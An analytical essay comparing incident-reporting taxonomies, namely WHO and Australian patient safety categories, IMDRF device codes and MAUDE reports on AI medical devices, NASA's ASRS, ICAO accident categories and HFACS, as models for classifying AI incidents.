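The Australian search results could mean that general categories hide technological causes, or only that the categories were out of date. For finding incidents, England's experience supports the second explanation, since one new option made software-related incidents visible. Specialised lists also go out of date, and Magrabi's grew from 32 types to 36 within about two years. But the American forms had been updated and still provided little information about why the software failed. That part of the problem seems to be a lack of detail, which a yes-or-no question about technology can't supply.

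Jabin (2026) argues in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* that no amount of detail would make a classification system adequate. For example, a doctor might enter a drug order twice because of the design of the screen and the way the work is organised. Depending on the scheme, this is a medication error, a user error, a workflow issue or a software design problem, and each label leaves out how several factors combined to cause it. If ten wards use the same screen, their reports may also look like ten separate incidents. Jabin adds that language models could sort reports faster and more consistently, but would have the same limits.

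Much of this is right, but it applies to every taxonomy, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a shared one and a separate one. The problem with the ten wards is also easier to solve than the rest, since a field for the product and its version would connect their reports. For a single serious failure, investigators can use several schemes together. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* does this for a heart intensive care unit that lost its monitoring data, partly because the ICPS doesn't explicitly focus on how information technology fails.

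Magrabi's list is specialised by technology, and much of it isn't medical. A bank can have a network configuration fault just as a hospital can. The list therefore doesn't prove that each sector needs its own cause codes for AI. The Australian case is evidence against using one broad set of causes for everything that goes wrong in health care, but hospitals and banks might still be able to share a detailed list for software or AI. Sharing is more plausible for machine faults than for problems between people and computers, because the reasons a nurse misreads a screen, for example, depend a good deal on the nurse's job. Such problems made up almost half of the Australian total.

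## Device problem codes and AI medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have gone further than WHO in classifying causes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, maintains one terminology for failures of any device, from hip implants to software that analyzes X-rays. *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026) reports that all IMDRF members except China and Russia have fully implemented the terminology. Two of the terminology's cause codes are specifically for AI, so it is a good test of whether a scheme built for all devices can reveal AI failures.

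### From a faulty device to a public record

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA. Besides deaths and serious injuries, manufacturers must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they need to act quickly to protect the public. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and only later covered software.

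The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, each report has a master record with the dates and the type of event. Linked tables hold the device's brand, model and lot number, patient details, the written account and some of the codes. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE gets four master records. The device table had 53,114 entries for 2000 and 2,888,001 for 2025.

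In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and the other products it regulates. It expected AEMS to replace MAUDE by the end of May, according to Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch doesn't change what device companies have to submit. AEMS therefore lets people search the reports in one place without giving them a shared taxonomy. However, IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) announces a step towards connecting the vocabularies, a crosswalk from the two broadest levels of its device problem codes to MedDRA, the drug regulators' vocabulary.

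### Seven groups of codes

The IMDRF terminology has seven groups of codes, and each report should have at least one code from every group. IMDRF (2026) works through 20 illustrative cases in its guide to choosing codes. One concerns AI software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays so that doctors look at those patients first. The software missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with COPD, a chronic lung disease, and the patient ended up in intensive care. The manufacturer found that the software's training data had included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the software had mistaken shadows that are common in COPD for normal variation.

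| Group | What it records | Codes for the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | What the device did wrong | False negative result |
| G: component | Which part was involved | Computer software |
| E: clinical signs | The patient's symptoms or condition | Pneumonia |
| F: health impact | The consequences for the patient | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment, disease progression, worsening of an existing condition |
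| B: type of investigation | How the manufacturer investigated | Review of event logs, analysis of information from the hospital |
| C: findings | What the investigation found | AI training or validation problem |
| D: conclusion | The root cause | Cause traced to AI training or validation process |

The codes in groups E and F describe harm, and those in C and D describe cause. If a doctor had caught the mistake in time, the health impact codes would change, but the cause codes would stay the same because the training data would still be unbalanced. If a worn-out detector had blurred the image instead, the cause codes would change, but the patient would still have pneumonia.

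The device problem codes are separate from both. The IMDRF wants them to be factual rather than speculative, and a follow-up report should still give the problem that people observed at the time. The cause codes can start as "pending" and change when the investigation ends, so a company can report the problem by the legal deadline even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

MAUDE also has an older field, event type, which causes problems because it lacks this separation. Its main options are death, injury and malfunction, so a single list offers patient outcomes and a device fault as alternatives. Among the reports they studied, Babic and colleagues found two classed as deaths. Both were about users of a blood glucose meter, and neither report linked the death to the meter. The IMDRF's health impact group has a code for this situation, "death not related to reported adverse event".

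Another of their examples is less convincing. A hospital patient's heart analysis wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the device didn't cause it. But the patient may well have been harmed, and under the FDA's rules a user's error can make an event reportable. The label seems defensible as a harm code and misleading only when somebody reads it as a cause, which is a good reason to have a separate field for causes.

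### What the codes leave out

The pneumonia problem appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. None of the codes in the IMDRF's worked example records the update. An engineer would probably want to know about it first, but would have to find it in the written account.

The conclusion codes are also broad on purpose. The IMDRF says a loose nozzle on a production line belongs under "cause traced to manufacturing", and that it would be wrong to add a code for every type of machinery. By the same logic, one AI code has to cover training data with too few elderly patients, mislabelled images and poor testing. The image model that fails on dim or blurred pictures would get the same device problem, finding and conclusion codes as the pneumonia software, even though one manufacturer needs to add blurrier pictures to its training data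 and the other needs to add older patients.

Manufacturers can add more detailed terms for their own use, as long as each one falls under an existing IMDRF term. This common core with extensions lets a company study its own products closely while regulators compare reports at the broader level. However, the extensions stay within the company, so two companies could discover the same detailed cause without either learning of the other's finding.

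Component codes help with part of this problem. If capacitors fail in several kinds of device, the code for capacitors can reveal a trend that the devices' names would hide. But the code identifies a kind of part, not a particular product. The code "Computer software" would cover the shared image model and nearly every other program in a hospital. MAUDE identifies the finished device by brand, model and lot number, and has no separate field for an AI model that the manufacturer bought from someone else.

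### Two codes for AI

The IMDRF added both AI codes in March 2022, according to Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates*. Before then, a manufacturer that traced a failure to its training data had to use a more general code. The new codes cover training, in which developers fit a model to data, and validation, in which they check how well it works. Japan's regulator, the PMDA, explicitly includes machine learning, the technique behind most medical AI, in its definition of the finding code.

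Neither code clearly covers a model that was sound at release and got worse later. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a hospital uses a model on older men after the developer trained it on younger ones. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes. An investigator could stretch the training codes to include both, but the record would then no longer distinguish a developer's poor work from a hospital's use of the model on the wrong patients.

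The terminology has grown since then, but mostly in areas other than AI. PMDA's *IMDRF不具合用語集*, the Japanese release notes, shows that the 2025 release added no terms about AI. The 2026 release added no terms for device problems or root causes, according to the IMDRF (2026) release notes. Users requested 380 changes in that cycle and the IMDRF accepted 128, so a gap can be closed if someone requests a change and the maintainers agree.

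Outsiders can't search by the AI codes, which is a larger obstacle. The FDA's downloadable files include the codes for device problems and patients' symptoms, but not those for findings or root causes. A researcher can easily retrieve every false negative result, including those from ordinary laboratory tests, but not every failure that manufacturers traced to AI training. Researchers therefore have to start from a list of AI products and look for reports on each one, or search the written accounts. Wang, Lyell and colleagues built text classifiers to find the rare machine learning events in MAUDE because expert review is slow and costly.

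### What researchers found in the reports

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia, including Magrabi, who also worked on the study of 42,616 hospital incidents, published an early analysis of MAUDE reports on machine learning devices. They sorted the events by consequence and by where the problem arose, from the data going into the device to how people used the result.

Problems with data input contributed to 82% of the events. Most of these problems arose while acquiring the data, before the algorithm processed it. Only 16% of the events involved actual harm, while 66% were hazards and 4% were near misses, so a collection limited to harm would have excluded most of the events.

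Problems with the device itself made up 93% of events and problems with its use only 7%, but use problems were 4.2 times as likely to cause harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). With an overall harm rate of 16%, this implies that roughly 55% of use problems led to harm, compared with 13% of device problems. Use problems would then account for about a quarter of the harmful events. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* gives the example of people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitors couldn't detect heart attacks and weren't meant to, but some people put off getting help because of the reading.

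In the IMDRF's terms, nothing was wrong with those monitors. The conclusion code "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which also dates from March 2022, seems to fit best. It isn't specific to AI, since people can misunderstand a simple thermometer in much the same way. Here, a general cause code describes an AI incident quite well.

Babic and colleagues later examined a wider set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and the blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. According to the article's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its table the four largest product codes account for 82%. Even at the lower figure, the reports are so concentrated that an overall percentage for "AI failures" in MAUDE may mostly describe a microbe identifier and a glucose meter.

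The numbers also don't show that these two products are dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how much each device is used. Several of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, including one case in which the user had an expired cartridge of test strips. A system that relays alarms from patients' monitors had only two reports, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

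The reports on AI devices were often incomplete. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. The event location was missing from every AI device report and from 90.1% of all device reports. The location field is in a part of the form meant for hospitals and distributors, so it would probably be blank in a report that came only from the manufacturer, whatever the device.

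*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern among 691 devices. Only 36, or 5.2%, had any adverse events in the FDA's data. The 489 events included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have worked well, been little used, or failed without anyone noticing.

Recalls are another source, since a company usually has to investigate a problem before it withdraws or corrects a product. MedTech Dive describes a 2025 study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events. The most common "causes" were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. These describe what the device did, and an IMDRF coder would put them under device problems. A 2026 study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, instead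 highlights problems with use. The two studies cover much the same market, but their categories differ, so it is hard to say whether their findings conflict.

### Why the AI cause stays hidden

A report on an AI device may give no AI cause because the scheme has no suitable code, the reporter left out available information, or the reporter had no way of knowing the cause.

Codes for drift, for a change introduced by an update and for a badly calibrated model would be reasonable additions. The IMDRF could add them without disturbing the rest of the terminology, as it did with the training codes. But new codes only help when the problem is a missing code. Publishing the cause codes that manufacturers already submit would probably help more, since the public files don't currently show how often the two existing AI codes are used.

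Poor reporting is harder to fix with categories. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists some familiar reasons for it: staff don't realise that a device was involved, don't know how to report, or work in places where reporting isn't the custom. In one case that Babic and colleagues quote, the user of a glucose meter refused to troubleshoot with the company. Making fields compulsory has limited value, because every group of IMDRF codes includes one for missing or pending information. The IMDRF's rules therefore let a manufacturer that knows only the device's name submit a fully coded report.

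Those codes are still useful because they distinguish a missing term from missing information, which many schemes would put together under "other". A coder who understands the event but can't find a term for it chooses "appropriate term/code not available" and should suggest a term for the maintainers to consider adding. A coder who doesn't know enough about the event chooses "insufficient information". Counting the two separately for AI devices would give a rough idea of whether the vocabulary or the reporting is the bigger problem. Outsiders could do this for device problems from the public files, but not for causes.

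Individual reporters can't determine the cause of some events. The FDA warns that its reports alone can't establish cause, and AI adds a difficulty that better reporting wouldn't remove. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have worked correctly, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy.

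Now suppose that the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. If the prediction were right and the patients' results were independent, the expected number and its standard deviation would be

$$100 \times 0.8 = 80, \qquad \sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$$

Thirty is more than 12 standard deviations below 80, so the device is almost certainly overestimating the risk. But a doctor who sees only one of the 70 healthy patients has no evidence of a malfunction to report, so a code for "poor calibration" would go unused.

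A failure that affects some groups more than others is hidden in the same way, because it shows up only when somebody compares error rates between groups. In the pneumonia case, the manufacturer started with one patient and found a fault in its training data, but only by examining that data. The 2025 IMDRF release at least added a code for investigations in which the manufacturer couldn't obtain the software's data or logs, so that manufacturers can record such failures as unexplained.

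As an alternative to incident reports for problems of this kind, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether the device treats similar patients alike. Labels could also state which patients the developer had tested the device on. A doctor at the clinic with the faulty image model would see one missed tumour, but a manufacturer that compared the model's error rates on sharp and blurred images could find the weakness before anyone filed a report.

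## Confidential aviation reports and aviation's shared categories

Manufacturers file most reports on medical devices because the law requires them to. Pilots, mechanics and other aviation staff in the US can also report problems voluntarily, in their own words, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, funds it. Accidents come under a separate international scheme with fixed categories.

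ASRS began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

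### From the cockpit to an alert

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, about 69% came from pilots and 15% from flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together sent fewer than 10%.

People who have broken a rule have a strong reason to report it. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within 10 days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the exceptions, which include crimes, accidents, and pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS forwards reports about crimes instead of processing them.

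A report then goes through these steps:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days, give it a broad category and decide how much more work it needs.
2. Staff combine it with any other reports on the same event.
3. If it merits full analysis, an analyst codes it in detail and may telephone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
4. Staff remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
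5. After a final check of the coding, the anonymous record enters a public database.

The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it. In March 2025, for example, the captain of a Boeing 737 MAX 8 noticed that the aircraft was set to slow down far too early in its descent, and suspected a programming error in its navigation database. On 18 April, ASRS sent the captain's account to Boeing, the FAA, pilots' unions and others. The covering letter of NASA's *B737 MAX 8 Autoflight Anomaly* (2025) warns that ASRS couldn't assess whether the report was accurate or how serious the problem was.

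ASRS can't force anyone to act on an alert, but people often do. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather, and an FAA office promised to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

NASA reports that ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports probably never get detailed codes. When Linda Connell directed the system, the news outlet InvestigateWest reported that only 20% of reports were fully processed, and Connell said funding had been flat since 1997.

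### One event in codes and in words

NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) is 16 pages long. Its main facets are the time and place, the weather and light, the aircraft, the component, the people involved, what went wrong, how someone noticed it, and the result. Three more facets cover causes: a dozen human factors that coders can attach to each person, a list of contributing factors, and a single "primary problem". HFACS, an aviation cause taxonomy that other industries also use, covers the role of management in more detail. Dozens of options on the ASRS form apply only to drones, so the form works as a common core with an extension.

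The table shows part of a record from NASA's *Multi-Engine Turbojet Aircraft Upsets Incidents* (2024). A passenger jet was approaching Indianapolis on autopilot, following the glide slope, a radio signal that marks the correct angle of descent. At about 2,500 feet the signal disappeared.

| Facet | Codes | What the pilots wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Autoflight system, malfunctioning | The autopilot dived, then began a go-around that neither pilot remembered selecting |
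| Human factors | Human-machine interface, confusion; for the first officer, also situational awareness | Both hesitated while they tried to understand what the aircraft was doing |
| Anomaly | Includes critical equipment problem, ground equipment issue, loss of control in flight | The aircraft nearly stalled |
| Detector | Flight crew | They received no warning messages or alarms |
| Result | Includes overrode automation, executed go-around, regained control | The captain switched off the autopilot and flew by hand |
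| Contributing factors | Aircraft, airport, air traffic control equipment or navigation facility, human factors | The first officer thought closer monitoring might have caught the problem sooner |
| Primary problem | Air traffic control equipment or navigation facility | The signal failed again at the same height on the second approach |

The failure recurred in the same place, which is the best evidence that the fault was on the ground, but the codes leave this out. They also leave out that the pilots disagreed about the second approach. The captain remembered flying it by hand, while the first officer remembered the autopilot starting to dive again before the captain switched it off. ASRS doesn't investigate such differences, so the "primary problem" is an expert's interpretation of two people's memories.

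The list of contributing factors includes "software and automation", but the coder didn't choose it for the Indianapolis flight. Another coder did choose it for an Airbus A220 whose autopilot kept switching itself on during takeoff and climb. A search for that code would find the A220 and miss the Indianapolis flight, although both reports concern an autopilot that did something its crew hadn't asked for. A search for the component code, "autoflight system", would find both. Coding reports on several facets can help a searcher find related reports even when coders disagree about the cause.

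Some codes are wrong. One crew lost an engine at 22,000 feet, and the record classes the loss of control that followed as a "ground event". The form lists "loss of aircraft control" under both ground and in-flight events, so the mistake was easy to make, and it got past the final check. One mistake doesn't give an error rate, but anyone counting in-flight losses of control by that code would miss this case.

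### Counts that can't become rates

NASA distributes ASRS records with a warning that they can't show how common a problem is. For instance, ASRS gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near collisions may appear to cluster in one area just because pilots there know more about ASRS. The FAA likewise advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says people commonly treat the data as statistically valid anyway.

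Trends in the yearly totals can be misleading. According to NASA, reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. The pandemic had stopped much of the world's flying, so the drop is almost no evidence that flights became safer.

NASA does think that the number of reports gives a minimum number of events, so if 881 people report a certain kind of event, it happened at least 881 times. This holds only if staff have merged all duplicate reports and the reporters are right about what happened. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

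### Shared categories for accidents

Accidents are easier to count because an airliner crash rarely goes unnoticed. Governments report them to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, through its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP). ICAO describes the ADREP taxonomy as a compilation of attributes and their possible values. The attributes include the type of aircraft, the phase of flight, the damage, the level of injury, and the factors that describe or explain each event.

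In Europe, aviation authorities enter reports into software called ECCAIRS. According to the *Coding Guide Checklist* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, they code reports mainly to make them retrievable, since piles of documents are cumbersome to use. ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard* includes an attribute called "occurrence category", with values such as "aerodrome" for problems with an airport's design or services.

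Those categories come from the Common Taxonomy Team. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of US officials and industry leaders, set it up in 1999. According to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, they did so because organisations described safety events in different terms, which made data hard to share and analyze, and because existing taxonomies often had no place for hazards from new technology.

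ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) contains 36 categories, including turbulence, loss of control in flight, and leaving the runway. Each has a definition and notes on borderline cases. For example, a passenger injury caused by turbulence belongs under turbulence rather than cabin safety. An event can belong to several categories, so an engine failure that leads to a loss of control goes under both. "Other" and "unknown" are separate categories, much like the equivalent codes for medical devices.

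The categories mostly describe what happened rather than why, which makes them closer to the device problem codes in medicine than to a list of causes. None is specifically for software. For example, a false collision warning caused by faulty equipment is grouped with landing gear that won't come down, under failures of systems other than the engines.

The shared categories have worked fairly well for new technology. The team accommodated drones largely by revising its notes, so that a lost data link can count as a loss of control and a flat battery comes under "fuel". Bird strikes were in "other" until 2008, when the team gave them their own category and suggested that users recode their old records. Recoding avoids the break in the figures that a new category usually causes, if the old records contain enough detail to identify bird strikes.

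AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that turbulence was the most common category of airliner accident in 2025 for the fourth year running, with 26 events, compared with 35 in 2024 and an average of 22.6 a year from 2020 to 2024. The Aviation Safety Network compiled these figures using ICAO's shared categories. It could have tracked turbulence consistently with its own categories, but using ICAO's lets other organisations compare their data with its figures.

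Comparing accident rates also requires agreement on what counts as an accident and which flights to include. According to *Harmonised Accident-Rate Reporting*, regulators and trade organisations often used different definitions and measured different but overlapping parts of the industry. In 2010 the European Commission, the US Department of Transportation, ICAO and the airlines' association IATA agreed to work out what safety information they could exchange.

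Even with detailed definitions, classifying accidents takes judgement. An ICAO expert group reviews the classification of each year's accidents to airplanes weighing more than 5,700 kg. Its members come from about 17 states and from international organisations and manufacturers, including Boeing and Airbus. It would be fairly easy to copy ICAO's definitions into an AI taxonomy, but much harder to assemble a similar group for accidents in every sector that uses AI.

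Aviation still uses crosswalks too. ICAO doesn't expect organisations to change their existing systems immediately, and offers the common categories as a target for new systems. In the Asia-Pacific region, ICAO had to map an airspace monitoring group's categories onto the common ones to see what its data meant for the risk of midair collisions. The Flight Safety Foundation warns of the information loss that usually comes with crosswalks. If one closely regulated industry still needs crosswalks, a shared AI taxonomy is unlikely to eliminate them.

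### How much did the categories contribute?

The crash of TWA 514 suggests that in 1974 airlines needed a way to share accounts of incidents more than they needed shared categories. Another airline had already understood the misleading approach well enough to tell its own pilots. TWA's crew needed to hear the same account, and a code for "misunderstood clearance" in a shared database would have been a poor substitute.

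Alerts don't depend much on codes either. An ASRS analyst can send an alert after reading one convincing account, as with the 737 MAX, because the analyst knows enough about flying to recognise a hazard that nobody has reported before. By contrast, a drug safety analyst who uses the proportional reporting ratio usually needs several reports with the same code before a signal appears.

Legal protection seems to matter at least as much, because analysts would have had far fewer reports to read if people hadn't trusted the system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute the success of ASRS to removing identities from reports, limiting the use of reports for enforcement, and involving the industry early. They also cite research finding that putting NASA in charge promoted trust because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

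Voluntary reports can't replace investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, connected TWA 514 with the earlier near miss. But investigators often have to reconstruct a dead crew's mistakes from incomplete facts. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that incidents have an advantage because pilots survive them and are usually willing to explain what happened if they are assured of protection.

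The codes mainly help people find reports. Users have searched the public database over 420,000 times since 2006, and ASRS staff also run searches for accident investigators, airlines and others. NASA lists its "time-tested" taxonomy among the system's advantages, alongside expert analysts and immunity provisions. NASA also offers ready-made sets of 50 records on a topic, but staff still screen these records for relevance. It tells users that "the real power" of the data is in the narratives.

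One narrative shows why. The captain of a Boeing 737-800 struggled to keep the wings level when the aircraft began rolling violently just after takeoff. The codes list a critical equipment problem, workload and time pressure, but don't name a component. The narrative adds that other crews had recorded milder problems with the same controls about two weeks earlier. The captain had checked only the last three days of the maintenance log, and resolved to check the last two weeks in future. Another pilot could adopt that habit the same day, but couldn't learn it from the codes.

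Researchers have tried to extract this sort of information automatically. *Aviation Safety Report Data* provides a large collection of ASRS narratives for training software to identify causes, including a smaller set labelled by hand with the factors that shaped each event. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a set of NASA slides from 2025, uses language models to find signs of resilience, such as crews learning from an event to prepare for the next one. The ASRS form has codes for results such as "regained aircraft control", but none for what a crew learned.

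These contributions are hard to separate more precisely because nobody has run ASRS without its codes or its immunity. NASA credits the system with helping to bring about better teamwork training for crews, collision warning equipment and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical phases of flight. NASA is judging its own programme, and acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it prevented. Still, the evidence suggests that the narratives, the expert readers and the legal protection contributed most to finding new hazards, while shared categories mattered more for retrieving reports and comparing accidents.

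### Copying the model

Confidential aviation reporting spread to Britain in 1982, and later to Canada, Brazil, Japan and other countries. NASA lists rail, medicine, firefighting and shipping among the other fields that have applied the model. In 2000, NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to create a Patient Safety Reporting System for the department's hospitals, also with voluntary reports and NASA as the outside party. This adoption doesn't show that reporting made those fields safer.

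The results in American rail were disappointing. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) keeps the central feature of ASRS, with NASA acting as an independent third party for the rail regulator. But only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, according to figures cited by Wei and Heim, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

The number of companies in C3RS may understate its reach, since a few large railroads could employ many of the workers. Still, low participation looks like a bigger problem than poor categories. C3RS operates through agreements between the regulator and individual railroads, whereas ASRS is open to everyone in aviation. An AI incident reporting system modeled on C3RS would depend on each developer agreeing to join, while one modeled on ASRS could take reports from employees and users of any company.

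Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. They examined reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and medicine, and compared systems by features such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They argue that AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing and have been reluctant to disclose technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A relationship as close as the one between the FAA and airlines could raise fears in AI that companies would capture their regulator.

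Their most relevant objection to a single scheme is that aviation reports come from one industry, whereas harms from general-purpose AI occur in many. An experienced pilot can judge most reports about flying, but nobody has comparable experience of radiology, driving and banking, so a shared AI reporting system would need several groups of readers who talk to one another. It would probably also have to handle both safety incidents and violations of rights, which most of the systems Wei and Heim studied don't do.

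But Wei and Heim think fragmented reporting makes it harder to combine data and learn from it. In US cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Wei and Heim also describe a middle option. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for many kinds of reports, and it passes pollution reports to the environmental regulator and train accident reports to the rail regulator. The reporter doesn't need to know which agency is responsible, and each agency can keep using its own categories.

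A centre like this could receive all three reports about the faulty image model before sending them to the health, road and banking regulators. Even without a shared cause code, its staff might notice that each report involved a dim or blurred picture. A field for the underlying model would also help, but confidentiality could prevent its contents from being published. Until 1995, ASRS removed aircraft makes and models from its public records. Removing an AI model's name would likewise protect its developer, but it would also hide the most direct link between the three cases.

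## HFACS: an aviation cause taxonomy used in other industries

ICAO's shared categories mostly record what happened to an aircraft. Aviation uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to record why it happened. HFACS grew out of US naval accidents in the 1990s and has since spread to mining, rail, shipping and surgery. Its use in these industries is probably the most direct test available of whether cause codes developed in one sector work in others.

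In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000), HFACS developers Shappell and Wiegmann started from estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. They thought blaming the aircrew explained about as much as telling patients they are "sick".

### Four levels of failure

HFACS takes its structure from the psychologist James Reason's 1990 model of accidents at nuclear power plants. The last step before an accident is usually an unsafe act by an operator, which Reason called an active failure. Latent failures, such as poor training or a budget cut, contribute to that act and can go unnoticed for a long time. This is called the Swiss cheese model because Reason pictured each level of the organization as a slice with holes in it, with an accident happening when the holes line up.

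Shappell and Wiegmann liked Reason's Swiss cheese model but criticized it for not defining the holes. They drew up a list of the holes from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the army, the air force and civil agencies.

| Level | Categories in the 2000 version |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations |
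| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, crew resource mismanagement, personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
| Organizational influences | Resource management, organizational climate, operational process |

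A skill-based error is a slip in a task people do without much thought, such as lowering the landing gear. In a decision error, the pilot carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. A violation is routine if it is habitual and supervisors tolerate it, so anyone who codes a violation as routine also has to look at the supervisors.

One of Shappell and Wiegmann's examples is an airliner that took off from Washington in icing conditions in January 1982, stalled and fell into the Potomac River. A coder would work backwards from the crash:

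1. The captain continued the takeoff with too little thrust. This was deliberate and a bad choice, so it is a decision error.
2. The first officer had pointed out that the engine instruments didn't look normal, and the captain repeatedly dismissed the warning. Poor coordination of this kind is crew resource mismanagement.
3. Somebody had put these two pilots together. Shappell and Wiegmann suspect that the crew combined a domineering captain with a much more junior colleague, which would be a planned inappropriate operation.
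4. The accident also brought training and staffing problems to light. If they resulted from management's decisions about money or hiring, they belong under resource management.

The official accident report didn't specifically address the pairing of the pilots. The third step therefore shows the best thing about HFACS, that it prompts questions investigators might not otherwise ask. It also shows the risk that someone coding from a finished report will fill a level with a plausible guess.

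### Leaving the cockpit

The categories needed only modest changes to work outside aviation. A later general version replaces "crew resource mismanagement" with "communication, coordination and planning", and "personal readiness" with "fitness for duty". It also adds two preconditions, the physical environment and the technological environment, which bring the total to 19 categories.

Some industries have made further changes. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes a mining version that keeps the four levels and adds a fifth, "outside factors", for pressures such as government regulation and environmental campaigns. The mining industry in Queensland, Australia, also renamed skill-based errors "routine disruption errors". The US Department of Defense kept the four levels, with 20 main categories, and added 147 much finer "nanocodes"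 beneath them. Rail versions have the same basic structure.

In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply HFACS to observations of heart operations. Agreement between the analysts, measured by kappa, was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in another, which is respectable for a scheme first developed for naval aviation.

Using the same categories has let researchers compare industries. According to Ergai, skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act in most industries, but violations were most common in construction, where workers often misused protective equipment. Mental states such as fatigue and stress were often the leading precondition, but the physical environment led in mining, the technological environment in shipping, and communication and coordination in heart surgery. These differences make sense, and they would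 have been much harder to see with separate taxonomies.

Berry, Strongfellow and Shappell (2009), in *Considering Trends Among Industrial Accidents*, compared seven data sources from five types of industry more formally. Some pairs differed significantly on an ordinary test, but none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. This could mean that people fail in similar ways across industries, or equally that the study was too small or its categories too broad to reveal real differences.

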